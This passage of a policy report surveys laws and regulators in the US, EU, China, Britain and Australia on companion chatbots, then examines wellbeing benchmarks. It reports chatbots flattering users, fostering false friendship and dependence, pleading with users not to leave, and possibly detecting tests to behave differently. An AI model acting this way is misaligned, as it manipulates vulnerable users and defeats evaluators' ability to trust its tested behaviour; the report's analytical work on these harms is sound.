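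Suppose the chatbot recommends the bar and she becomes ill. A California prosecutor could ask whether the operator had identified the risk and responded reasonably. Her parents could not sue under SB 1119 over a failure to do so, because their right to sue doesn't cover the risk assessment, but they could still bring an ordinary negligence claim. In New York, the attorney general would have no obvious case under S9051B, because the operator ignored Monday's conversation as the law required.

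This is a serious flaw, but legislators could fix it by adding a clause, and it isn't really an argument against regulating outputs. A more fundamental difference between the two approaches is how they treat mistakes. California's list of 14 works like negligence law. An operator that took reasonable measures has complied even if its chatbot sometimes flatters a child. New York's law looks more like strict liability, under which a company is responsible for a defect however careful it was.

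An operator could face large penalties if each prohibited reply counted as a separate violation, because the maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation. For example, if 100,000 users under 18 in New York each had two conversations a day with a chatbot, and one conversation in 10,000 contained a prohibited reply, there would be 20 prohibited replies a day and the operator would risk $500,000 a day. The operator could argue that a stray reply is not a "design feature", which is what the law prohibits. Brinsa reports that the Future of Privacy Forum considers it uncertain whether a single unexpected output could make an operator liable.

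However, an output rule is much easier for outsiders to check. A parent with a screenshot has evidence of a violation in New York, while a prosecutor in California needs to know what the company did beforehand and whether it was enough. A company can also write down reasonable measures that have little effect in practice. OpenAI's written policy already discouraged sycophancy when the company launched its most flattering update, and that policy would have been no defence under an output rule.

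California's wording seems better for flattery, because nobody can build a chatbot that never overpraises a child, and people will disagree about which replies count as overpraise. The case for New York's approach is stronger for replies that encourage suicide or secrecy. These are easier to recognise, and a company that can't keep them very rare probably shouldn't offer the product to children.

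### The dispute over vague wording

Critics of New York's law object mainly that companies can't tell what it prohibits. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that the law raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". One of the forum's examples is a chatbot that tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." This may count as flattery, and it suggests that the chatbot has feelings, but most adults would call it kind if the child had just admitted to being bullied.

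Business groups also worry about how many products the law covers. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo opposing an earlier version of the law, warned that the bill would cover tutoring programs, language-learning apps and coding assistants. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) objected that the bill treated a 16-year-old researching a school project like a 7-year-old playing games, and proposed protecting only children under 13. Its objection to treating all minors alike is reasonable, and California's looser memory rule for older teenagers shows that a law can set different rules by age. But a limit of 13 would have excluded both Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer.

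CCIA also argued that the bill conflicted with New York's 2025 law. Under the 2025 law, asking unprompted questions about a user's emotions is one feature of an AI companion, while under the newer law the same behaviour is unsafe for minors. This is odd but not contradictory, because the newer law leaves the older one in force and companies can still offer such companions to adults with the notices that the 2025 law requires.

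The bill's sponsors, Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblymember Alex Bores, replied mostly by pointing to the danger. Bores said legislators had to act to prevent deaths like Adam Raine's, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, and the Assembly passed the bill unanimously. In the floor debate, he argued that a company that can't make its chatbot safe for children should not offer it to them, according to the summary in Citizen Portal's *Assembly approves child‑safety AI bill, restricting certain chatbot features for minors*. After the signing, Gonzalez said the law puts "real guardrails on how chatbots talk to children", LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

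These replies justify strict rules and make companies bear the uncertainty because they chose to offer their products to children. But an engineer still can't tell from them whether "I'm proud of you" is legal. The law lets the attorney general settle that by regulation, but it takes effect only nine weeks after Hochul signed it, so companies may have to guess at first. A cautious company would probably make its chatbot blander with minors or bar them from using it. The sponsors might accept either result, though a lonely teenager who loses a useful source of advice might object. Critics also argue that the vague wording violates the First Amendment.

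### Which products fall under the laws

A law on companion chatbots may or may not apply to ChatGPT, which matters because far more people use ChatGPT than any companion app. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies have tried to get states to write safety rules that exempt some of their key products.

S9051B almost certainly covers assistants. The law applies to any generative AI system that people talk to in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It exempts customer service, research and technical tools only if they can't discuss anything else, so ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't qualify for the exemption. The broad laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska probably cover assistants as well.

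It is less clear whether California's definition covers assistants. SB 1119 borrows its definition from SB 243, which Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025) summarises as a system "capable of sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions" and of meeting social needs. The word "capable" favours including assistants, because it refers to what a product can do, not how its maker sells it. An assistant that remembers its users and consoles them seems to qualify. But until a court decides, a company that wants to avoid Adam's Law could argue that its product is a tool that some people happen to confide in.

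Enforcement also varies. Only the attorney general can enforce New York's two laws, so enforcement depends largely on how many cases one office can handle and on who holds the post. Under S9051B, the attorney general can seek penalties and ask a court to take away profits or order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and the algorithms trained on it. In California, local prosecutors and families can also bring cases.

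### How little applies to adults

Most of these protections apply only to minors. For adults, companies must disclose that the chatbot is an AI and provide a referral if the user mentions suicide. Some states also prohibit chatbots from posing as therapists, and Washington prohibits them from claiming to be human. In Tobey and colleagues' description of the twelve laws, the duties to prevent manipulative engagement and emotional dependence are among the provisions for minors. Most of these laws therefore don't prohibit an app from pleading with an adult user not to leave, although a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices might.

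Most of the experimental evidence concerns adults, but legislators have other reasons to start with children. People widely accept limits on what companies may do to children, whereas an adult can object that the state should not decide how friendly his chatbot may be. The deaths that brought parents to legislative hearings were also mostly of teenagers.

Adults may still benefit indirectly from these protections for minors. In New York, an operator must treat users as minors until it has verified by an approved method that they are adults, and for now a user's own declaration that he is over 18 isn't enough. Adults who won't verify their age will therefore get the minors' version. In California, an operator can avoid determining ages by giving everyone the protections for children. Some companies may also decide that one restrained chatbot is cheaper to maintain than two versions. But an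 operator that earns more from a warmer, more flattering version has good reason to keep selling it to verified adults.

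## What have national regulators and other countries done?

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which is much older than chatbots, prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices toward customers of any age. The European Union and China have newer rules on manipulation that also cover adults. But regulators have rarely used any of these powers to change how a chatbot treats its users.

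### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. Neither test requires the company to have intended harm.

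Deception is usually easier to prove, as with the states' claims against OpenAI. In January 2025 three advocacy groups asked the FTC to investigate Luka, which makes Replika. Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025) summarises the allegations. The groups say that Luka advertised therapeutic benefits without clinical evidence, misstated research and used testimonials from customers who don't exist, and that Replika's human-like design deceives people into unhealthy attachments. The FTC could test the advertising claims against documents. The design claim is harder to test because most users know that Replika is a program and become attached to it anyway.

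A case about attachment would therefore probably have to rely on unfairness. The FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness says that a small harm to many people can be substantial, which would help the agency address the thinly spread harms that private lawsuits miss. But it also says that emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. The agency would have to show that users couldn't reasonably avoid the harm, and the company would reply that users could close the app. The agency's best answer is probably that people can't avoid a harm they have no way of noticing.

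The FTC has treated a product's design as unfair before. In 2022 it accused Epic Games of harming children by turning on voice and text chat by default in *Fortnite*, which exposed them to bullying by strangers. Epic agreed to change the default. It also paid $275 million, but for breaking a separate rule on children's privacy. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5, but it can order the company to stop and seek penalties if the company disobeys.

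In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of their chatbots on children and teenagers. The questions covered how the companies make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and what testing they do before and after release. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had pushed for the study after reports that employees had warned their own companies about doing too little to protect young users.

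These orders could produce evidence that only the companies hold, but they don't require anyone to change a product. The FTC issued them under section 6(b) of its founding law, which authorises broad studies with no specific law enforcement purpose. Such studies can be slow. The agency sent similar orders to social media and video streaming companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. The chatbot study doesn't seem to have produced a public report yet.

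### Congress and the attempt to override state laws

Several bills in Congress would set national rules on children's use of chatbots. The strictest is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbot companies to verify users' ages, and make it a crime to offer minors chatbots that encourage suicide or solicit sexual conduct.

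Later bills would let children use chatbots but restrict what the products may do. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes the SAFE KIDS Act, introduced that June, which aims in part to prevent unhealthy emotional dependence. A July bill from senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and prohibit romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

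In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Ambrose (2026) opposes blanket bans and age verification, which she considers failed ideas from social media regulation. She prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms. Her objection applies more strongly to the GUARD Act than to the later bills, because a ban would also cut off teenagers whom a chatbot helps. But parental controls do little for children whose parents never set them up.

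In June 2026 the US House of Representatives passed a package of online safety bills for young people by 267 votes to 117. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the package left out the general duty of care that many senators consider essential. Several senators called the package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. In August a Senate committee advanced four bills of its own, covering addictive design and AI chatbots. The two chambers would have to settle their differences before any of the bills could become law.

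Federal politicians have also tried to override state AI laws, arguing that companies can't follow 50 different sets of rules. A 2025 budget bill would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directing officials to draft a federal law overriding them. The draft had to exempt state child safety laws, so rules that protect only minors are politically safer than rules that protect adults.

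The executive order also asked the FTC to explain when a state law forces companies to deceive consumers. In July 2026 the agency proposed a policy statement warning that companies risk federal enforcement if they "alter or steer" their models' outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. The agency argues that consumers expect the most accurate answers a model can give, so steering it towards another goal without telling them is deceptive. A company could avoid liability by clearly disclosing the other goal.

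Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the proposal doesn't identify a single deceived consumer and that the Constitution protects such editorial choices. It notes that in 2004 the FTC refused to treat Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" as false advertising, because that would have meant judging the content of the news. A policy statement also can't repeal a state law. It only explains how the agency intends to interpret its own statute, and a court can reject that interpretation.

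The proposal may not threaten companion chatbot laws much, because those laws mostly restrict inaccurate output. A chatbot becomes more truthful when it stops flattering a teenager or claiming to have feelings. The same theory could also be used against operators. If consumers expect accuracy, a company also steers its model towards an undisclosed goal when it trains the model on thumbs-up ratings until it tells people what they want to hear. The FTC hasn't proposed this use, but its reasoning doesn't rule it out.

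### The European Union's ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. A regulator therefore doesn't need to prove that anyone intended to manipulate users.

The European Commission interprets "purposefully" broadly in its guidelines, even though the word seems to bring back a requirement of intent. On the Commission's reading, the ban can cover a system that learned manipulation in training, for example by gaming human feedback. The guidelines are more lenient where the manipulation is incidental and the company took appropriate measures to prevent it. They don't bind the courts, and a company accused under Article 5 would surely argue for a narrower reading.

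Even on the broad reading, the ban has high thresholds. The table shows how they apply to "I want to say one more thing", the most effective goodbye message that De Freitas and colleagues tested.

| Article 5 requires | Does the goodbye message qualify? |
|---|---|
| A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably, since it works through curiosity and gives no reason to stay |
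| Material distortion of behaviour, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | Arguable, since people stayed 98 seconds instead of 16 |
| A decision the person would not otherwise have made | Yes, for those who stayed because of it |
| Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Not from a single goodbye |

The last threshold will probably exclude most everyday flattery and clinginess. The best trials found small or no average effects on wellbeing, and a regulator can't easily call those significant. A chatbot that talked someone out of taking his medication would be a much stronger case.

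Article 5 also prohibits exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation", if this is meant to distort their behaviour or has that effect, and is likely to cause significant harm. The Act's preamble says that this harm may accumulate over time, so the ban could cover a chatbot that harms a teenager gradually through daily conversations. The list doesn't include loneliness. A regulator could argue that an isolated widower is in a specific social situation, but the phrase fits poverty more naturally.

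Fines for violating Article 5 can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities do most of the enforcement, but the Commission's AI Office can supervise products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT.

Article 50 requires much less of companies. Since 2 August 2026, they have had to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The notice must come no later than the first interaction. Unlike New York, the EU doesn't require a reminder every three hours, so someone who has talked to the same companion for a year may have seen the notice only once.

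The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices may cover more than the AI Act. It prohibits misleading or aggressive conduct that is likely to cause an average consumer to make a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made, even if the conduct causes no significant harm. Under the Commission's guidance, these decisions include continuing to use a service, such as by scrolling through a feed. Staying in a conversation after a chatbot sends a guilt-tripping message seems very similar.

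The Commission also plans to propose a Digital Fairness Act in the last quarter of 2026 to address dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation. The European Parliament and the member states must then agree on a text before it can become law, and that usually takes years.

### China's rules on emotional dependence

China has gone furthest in directly regulating users' dependence on AI. Its government consulted on a draft of the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services in December 2025 and January 2026, adopted the measures on 10 April 2026 and brought them into force on 15 July (Digital Policy Alert, *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services*). "Interim" means that the government expects to revise the measures, but companies must already comply with them.

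The measures cover services that imitate a human personality and provide "sustained emotional interaction" to the public in China. They exclude customer service, work assistants, education and research tools, unless these involve this kind of interaction. An assistant that regularly consoles its users may therefore fall under the rules even if its maker sells it as a tool.

Several of the prohibitions apply to users of any age, according to *New Rules on Human-like AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (Guo, 2026). Providers may not excessively please users, induce emotional dependence or addiction, damage users' real relationships, or use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions. Unlike the EU, China prohibits this manipulation even if the decision causes no significant harm.

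China also prohibits providers of human-like AI services from aiming to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *China Implements Measures on Human-like AI Interaction Services* (2026). An internal target for daily use might be evidence that a company broke this rule, although the company could say it only wanted people to find the product useful.

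China's rules also require a service to give users a reminder after more than two hours of continuous use, show a pop-up when it detects signs of dependence, and intervene in cases of extreme distress, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that providers may not offer minors virtual romantic partners or relatives.

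Providers can easily build a two-hour reminder, but detecting dependence is much harder because they see only messages and hours of use, which don't reliably show whether someone would be distressed without the chatbot.

Detection also requires providers to analyse very private conversations. The same measures prohibit content that incites subversion of the state, and the police ministry is one of the five bodies that issued them. Xinhua reports that users must have full control over their personal data, but someone who confides in a companion about politics as well as loneliness might still worry about who can read those conversations.

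Dong and Wang (2026), in *Precision Regulation of Human-like AI Interaction Services*, argue that the measures also define some key concepts poorly, don't make clear which companies carry which duties, and use too simple a test for who is vulnerable. They want regulators to treat a company that supplies a model differently from one that offers the chatbot, and to also consider users' mental state when judging who is vulnerable. Considering mental state seems right given the evidence on delusions, since a 30-year-old at the start of a psychotic illness may be at greater risk than a healthy 16-year-old.

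### Britain and Australia

British and Australian rules mainly concern harmful material. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires services to deal with illegal content and to protect children from some other kinds, such as material that encourages suicide. Parliament wrote it with social media and search engines in mind. Ofcom, the regulator, says the Act covers chatbots that search the web or let users share what they make, but a chatbot that talks only to one user at a time can fall outside it. In February 2026 the government promised to close this gap for illegal content.

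Australia regulates companion chatbots more directly. Since March 2026, industry codes registered with the country's eSafety Commissioner have required the chatbots to keep children from sexual material and from content that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. A company that ignores an order to comply risks a fine of up to A$49.5 million. But neither country's rules would do much about a chatbot that sided with a user in every quarrel, because they don't treat flattery as harmful content.

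### How the approaches compare

| | Who is protected | Intent or effect | Design or disclosure | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US (section 5) | Everyone | Effect | Either, depending on the case | The FTC, usually after harm or a complaint |
| EU (AI Act) | Everyone, with extra protection for vulnerable people | Either, if significant harm is likely | Design in Article 5, disclosure in Article 50 | National authorities and the AI Office |
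| China | Everyone, with extra rules for minors | Both the company's goals and the chatbot's behaviour | Both | The Cyberspace Administration and other agencies, partly through assessments and filings |
| Britain | Everyone for illegal content, children for other harmful content | Type of content | Mainly design | Ofcom |
| Australia (codes) | Mainly children | Type of content | Mainly design | The eSafety Commissioner |

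National rules are therefore less focused on children than American state laws are. The approaches differ most in how much harm a regulator has to show. If a chatbot left each of 100 million people very slightly worse off, the FTC could in principle add up those harms. Under Article 5, it is unsettled whether many trivial harms to a group amount to a significant one. In China, a regulator wouldn't need to add up the harms, because inducing dependence is itself a violation.

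A low threshold makes it easier for regulators to act on weak evidence, which is attractive while the long-term effects of chatbots are uncertain. It also gives officials wide discretion, because almost any popular companion chatbot could be accused of pleasing its users too much. That discretion is easier to accept in a country where companies can challenge regulators in independent courts.

China also differs in checking some services before harm occurs. Its measures provide for security assessments and for companies to file details of their algorithms with the government. Section 5 requires nothing similar. A filing can reveal a training target that users can't see, but only if the officials who read it know what to look for.

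### What regulators have enforced

In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka €5 million over Replika, the best-known penalty against a companion app. The authority found that Luka had no valid legal basis for processing users' personal data, explained its use of the data poorly, and had no effective way to keep minors out, although Luka claimed to exclude them. These findings had little to do with companionship itself. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) treats age verification as the most immediate lesson for other companies.

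The case began in February 2023, when the authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data. The order shows that an older privacy law can work quickly and against a foreign company. But the authority was enforcing the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which covers how companies handle people's information and has no rule about emotional pressure. Luka could therefore fix every fault behind the fine and still have Replika plead with users who say goodbye. No regulator appears to have fined a chatbot company under Article 5 of the AI Act so far.

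The FTC's AI cases have mostly been about false claims or fraud. In 2024 it announced Operation AI Comply, a group of cases that included a company selling an "AI lawyer" and several that promised people easy income. The FTC said then that there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". One of the cases was against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. In December 2025 the agency, under a new chairman, cancelled its order against Rytr because the original complaint had not shown a violation of section 5, according to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*.

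That reversal suggests that the current FTC is cautious about blaming AI companies for what their products can do, and the agency doesn't seem to have brought a case over emotional dependence. But the reversal doesn't rule out a case against a companion app, whose own messages go straight to the person who may be harmed. Rytr supplied a tool that its customers might have used to deceive others.

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over dangers to consumers. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) links the news to AI agents that had broken into outside websites. The agency gave no details, so its confirmation is not evidence that it is acting on companionship or flattery.

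Character Technologies, one of the seven companies in the FTC's study, has gone bankrupt. In October 2026, 40 state attorneys general asked for user protections in any sale of the company or its archive of private conversations. *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) explains that the company had restricted minors' access to some features voluntarily, so a buyer could restore it. A binding order would have made that harder.

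Australia's eSafety Commissioner has used powers much like the FTC's. In October 2025 the office sent legal notices to four companion chatbot companies, including Character Technologies, requiring them to explain how they protect children from sexual content and self-harm.

The largest visible change to products came in China. Xinhua reports that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of the country's major AI services, announced they were suspending their agent features shortly before the measures took effect. The timing suggests the rules were the reason. If so, the companies found it easier to withdraw the features than to make them comply, and people who found them useful also lost them.

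## Can independent tests and audits measure effects on users?

A regulator can't enforce a rule against flattery or dependence without a way to recognise them. Anyone with access to a model can test it by sending it messages and scoring the replies. An auditor can also examine the company's records, including conversations with real users, but only as far as the company agrees or the law requires.

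### How HumaneBench works

The public benefit corporation Building Humane Technology launched HumaneBench, one of the best-known wellbeing tests, in late 2025. It is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test prompts with a scoring rule. Its 800 scenarios include a teenager who asks whether to skip meals to lose weight and a student who plans to stay up all night before an exam. *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (Rumage, 2025) lists the eight principles behind the scoring, which include respecting users' attention, fostering healthy relationships and prioritising long-term wellbeing.

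Each model answers the scenarios first with its default settings, then with an instruction to put wellbeing first, and then with an instruction to disregard wellbeing. AI judges score the replies on a scale from 1 (helpful) to −1 (harmful).

ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails* reports that all 15 models behaved acceptably by default and improved by an average of 16% when told to prioritise wellbeing. When told to disregard it, ten turned harmful, and only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 held firm. Some accounts give different figures because the test's developers first announced results for 14 models. Building Humane Technology's *Can AI Be Humane?* reports that 71% of those 14 models (also ten) failed and three held firm. The developers seem to have added one model later, which passed.

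The instruction to disregard wellbeing goes in the system prompt, which the operator writes and users normally don't see, so the result mainly shows what an operator could make a model do. When asked whether it had feelings, Gemini 3 replied under this instruction, "do you feel that spark when we talk, too?" Rumage reports that the researchers also wanted to simulate users who steer a chatbot by expressing loneliness or dependency. But lonely users don't tell the chatbot to ignore their interests, so the test is weaker evidence of how it would respond to them.

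An average score also hides how bad the worst replies are. Suppose one model gives a fully helpful reply (scored 1) in 95% of scenarios and a harmful one (−1) in the other 5%. A second model gives a fully helpful reply in 80% of scenarios and a decent one (0.5) in the other 20%. Both average 0.9, but most parents would much prefer the second.

### From single replies to conversations

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, tested for manipulation more directly. It used 660 prompts to try to provoke six "dark patterns" in 14 models, all since replaced by newer ones. The patterns included favouring the developer's own products and fostering a false sense of friendship to retain the user. The models showed the targeted pattern in 48% of replies overall, with rates of 77% for false friendship and 13% for sycophancy.

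These rates don't show how often manipulation happens in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the prompts to elicit it. Researchers also define sycophancy differently. Kran and colleagues counted a reply as sycophantic if it was even slightly dishonest in order to reinforce the user's opinions. Cheng's team counted approval of people's actions, and found that models sided with 51% of posters whom Reddit readers had blamed. A company could accurately quote Kran's figure, and its critics could just as accurately quote Cheng's.

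HumaneBench and DarkBench also score replies one at a time, which works for detecting a false claim but not a pattern that develops over many conversations. "I'm here whenever you need me" is a kind thing to tell someone after a bad day, but it may have a different effect if a chatbot says it every night for a year to someone who has stopped ringing his friends.

Common Sense Media and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm lab had people test chatbots through long conversations. In April 2025 they judged companion chatbots an unacceptable risk for under-18s, after testers posing as teenagers had tried Character.AI, Nomi and Replika. That November they reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI often responded well to a short, explicit mention of suicide, but did worse in long conversations where signs of illness emerged gradually. Unlike a fixed prompt, a human tester can follow up on a hint,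 but this makes it harder to give every product the same test.

The company mpathic combines the two approaches in its mPACT benchmark. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), clinicians write the scenarios and trained psychologists hold the conversations. Fortune's *Chatbots are becoming mental health tools before they are ready* (2026) reports that the scenarios cover suicide risk, eating disorders and misinformation. But leading AI companies pay mpathic to improve their models, so it has a reason not to offend them.

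*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), the largest test, uses AI to play both the user and the judge. The team collected 809 desirable and undesirable behaviours from 26 sources, including HumaneBench and a Stanford list of chatbot harms. They generated three scenarios for each behaviour, each with a teenage and an adult version. In conversations of up to six exchanges, the simulated user tried to make the chatbot fail. Testing ten models produced 48,540 conversations.

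The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the undesirable one in 53.1%. Rates of avoiding undesirable behaviour varied far more between models, from 29.8% to 68.4%. The models were especially poor at not inviting the user to come back, which they managed in only one of 60 conversations (1.7%), with six conversations per model.

The transcripts show how a chatbot can give in to pressure from a user. A simulated user complained that her sister had answered her worries about work with unwanted advice. Gemini 3.7 Flash at first explained that an AI's understanding differs from a person's, and it would have scored well on a test that stopped there. But when the user pressed the comparison, it offered itself as a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

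Six exchanges are still very few compared with months of use. *The measurement problem we can't ignore*, an article by one of HumaneBench's developers, mentions simulating a year of use with AI-generated users. This might show whether a chatbot's manner changes over time. But a simulated user has no real friendships to lose, so any loneliness it reported at the end of the year would only be another model's guess at how a person would feel.

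Real conversations avoid that problem. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 114 Character.AI and Replika conversations donated by adults. Annotators looked for 14 behaviours associated with relying on a chatbot too much, such as struggling to disengage or leaving important judgments to it. At least one appeared in 63.2% of conversations but in only 9.8% of users' messages, so someone reading single messages would mostly see ordinary talk. Signs of harm appeared in 10.5% of conversations.

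Most of these users therefore showed some reliance without visible harm, and an alert at every instance would mostly annoy people. Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding to recurring patterns instead. AI models that anyone can download detected 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily in at least one setup, so operators could probably look for such patterns themselves. The sample may be unusual, since only 167 of the 303 users surveyed agreed to donate their conversations.

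### Who judges the replies?

One person spending five minutes on each of ImpactBench's conversations would need about two years of full-time work to read them all. AI graders are far cheaper. RAND found that in several cases an AI grader was at least as accurate as people without special expertise, at less than a thousandth of the cost.

ImpactBench's AI judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of cases. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, so researchers use Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

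kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

With chance agreement at 50%, the judge's chance-corrected agreement is (0.833 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.67, which is two-thirds of the way from guessing to perfect agreement. However, only 36 conversations had the several reviewers needed for a majority verdict.

The experts also disagreed with each other. Pairs of reviewers choosing from three verdicts agreed only 44% of the time on whether a chatbot had helped a learner work something out for himself. They agreed 73% of the time on whether it had corrected a user's false sense of intimacy. Some questioned whether feeling close to an AI is always harmful, and whether meeting people online counts as "real-world" connection. A more accurate AI judge wouldn't settle these questions, because they are disputes about what is good for people.

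The right reply also depends on what the user wants. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) presents a test with 230 invented scenarios. In most of the scenarios designed as traps, sympathy can distract a chatbot from the practical help someone needs. But in 35 scenarios the person wants only sympathy, and unrequested advice counts as a failure. A benchmark that always rewarded sympathy, or always rewarded practical help, would train chatbots to misread some users.

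AI judges may also favour models from their own family. Kran and colleagues used three judges, and Gemini rated replies from Gemini models as less biased towards Google than the other two judges did. ImpactBench's only judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models tested and came second at avoiding harm. The ranking might be right, but 36 conversations are too few to rule out favouritism. The ranking also depends on weighting. Luna falls from second to fourth if each of the 26 sources counts equally, instead of each conversation.

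Ordinary people comparing chatbots can often tell which one wrote the better email, but a short conversation gives them little evidence about which is safer. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), human raters declared far more ties on trust, ethics and safety than on how well the models did a task.

### Training to the test

Developers can improve a model's score by training it on the test, and Kran and colleagues suggest using DarkBench this way to remove dark patterns. This would be useful if the model learned to stop manipulating people, but it might only learn to avoid the phrases in the test. For example, a chatbot could drop pet names and still make people feel guilty for leaving. In Williams's experiments, extra safety training improved a chatbot's scores much more than its behaviour.

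Testers can keep some of their prompts secret and replace them regularly. If a model does much better on the public prompts than on new ones of equal difficulty, its developer has probably trained it on the public ones. HumaneBench is open source, which lets anyone check and improve it but also gives developers the questions in advance.

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues could not determine how often this happened, and warn that it could make behaviour worse as well as better, if a model produces the failure the test seems designed to elicit. Laboratory tests of Volkswagen's diesel cars were misleading because the cars' software detected an emissions test and cut pollution until it was over. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. The equivalent for chatbots is to examine conversations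 with real users.

Most tests don't use the product that the public uses. Researchers usually send prompts through a developer interface, without the app's system prompt, memory or safeguards. A model could therefore pass every test while a companion app built on it would fail, or the reverse.

Even so, higher scores can reflect real improvement. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that chatbots have become better at identifying suicide risk. OpenAI called the results "encouraging progress", and Anthropic said such reports help show where its safeguards hold up. OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could have stopped its April 2025 launch. That October, it said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models.

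### Does a good score predict a better life?

A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* explains that no single statistic can establish this. AI researchers often don't try to establish validity. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite a review of 445 benchmarks, only 16% of which had undergone any statistical testing. They acknowledge that their own test measures behaviour thought to affect wellbeing, and that passing it does not show that users become healthier or less dependent.

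Such substitutes have misled doctors. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. In a later large randomised trial, the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but patients who took them were more likely to die than those who did not.

The chatbot trials give some evidence of which benchmark scores matter. Many benchmarks lower a model's score for affectionate or emotional language, but warmth made no measurable difference to people's emotional health in Kirk's trial. Tests for flattery have more support, because flattery slightly reduced people's satisfaction with their social lives in Ibrahim's trial.

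A convincing validation study would also test whether a benchmark predicts such results. Researchers would take about five versions of a chatbot with different benchmark scores, publish their predictions, and then randomly assign consenting users to the versions for six months to a year. An independent team would measure loneliness, dependence and time with friends, and ask users whether they regretted decisions made with the chatbot's help. If the benchmark is valid, users of the higher-scoring versions should do better on these measures.

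The study needs several versions because a benchmark has a 50% chance of ranking two correctly by luck. With five versions, the chance of getting the whole order right by luck is one in 120. It also needs many people. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two versions, each needs roughly

16 / d²

users. If the versions differed by 0.05 standard deviations, that would be 6,400 users each, or 32,000 in total, before allowing for dropouts. This is far more than any of the chatbot trials recruited but very few for a company with a billion users. Researchers would need to recruit extra people who are isolated or have been mentally ill, because an average can miss harm to a minority. To avoid deliberately harming anyone, they could compare the current product only with versions they expect to be better.

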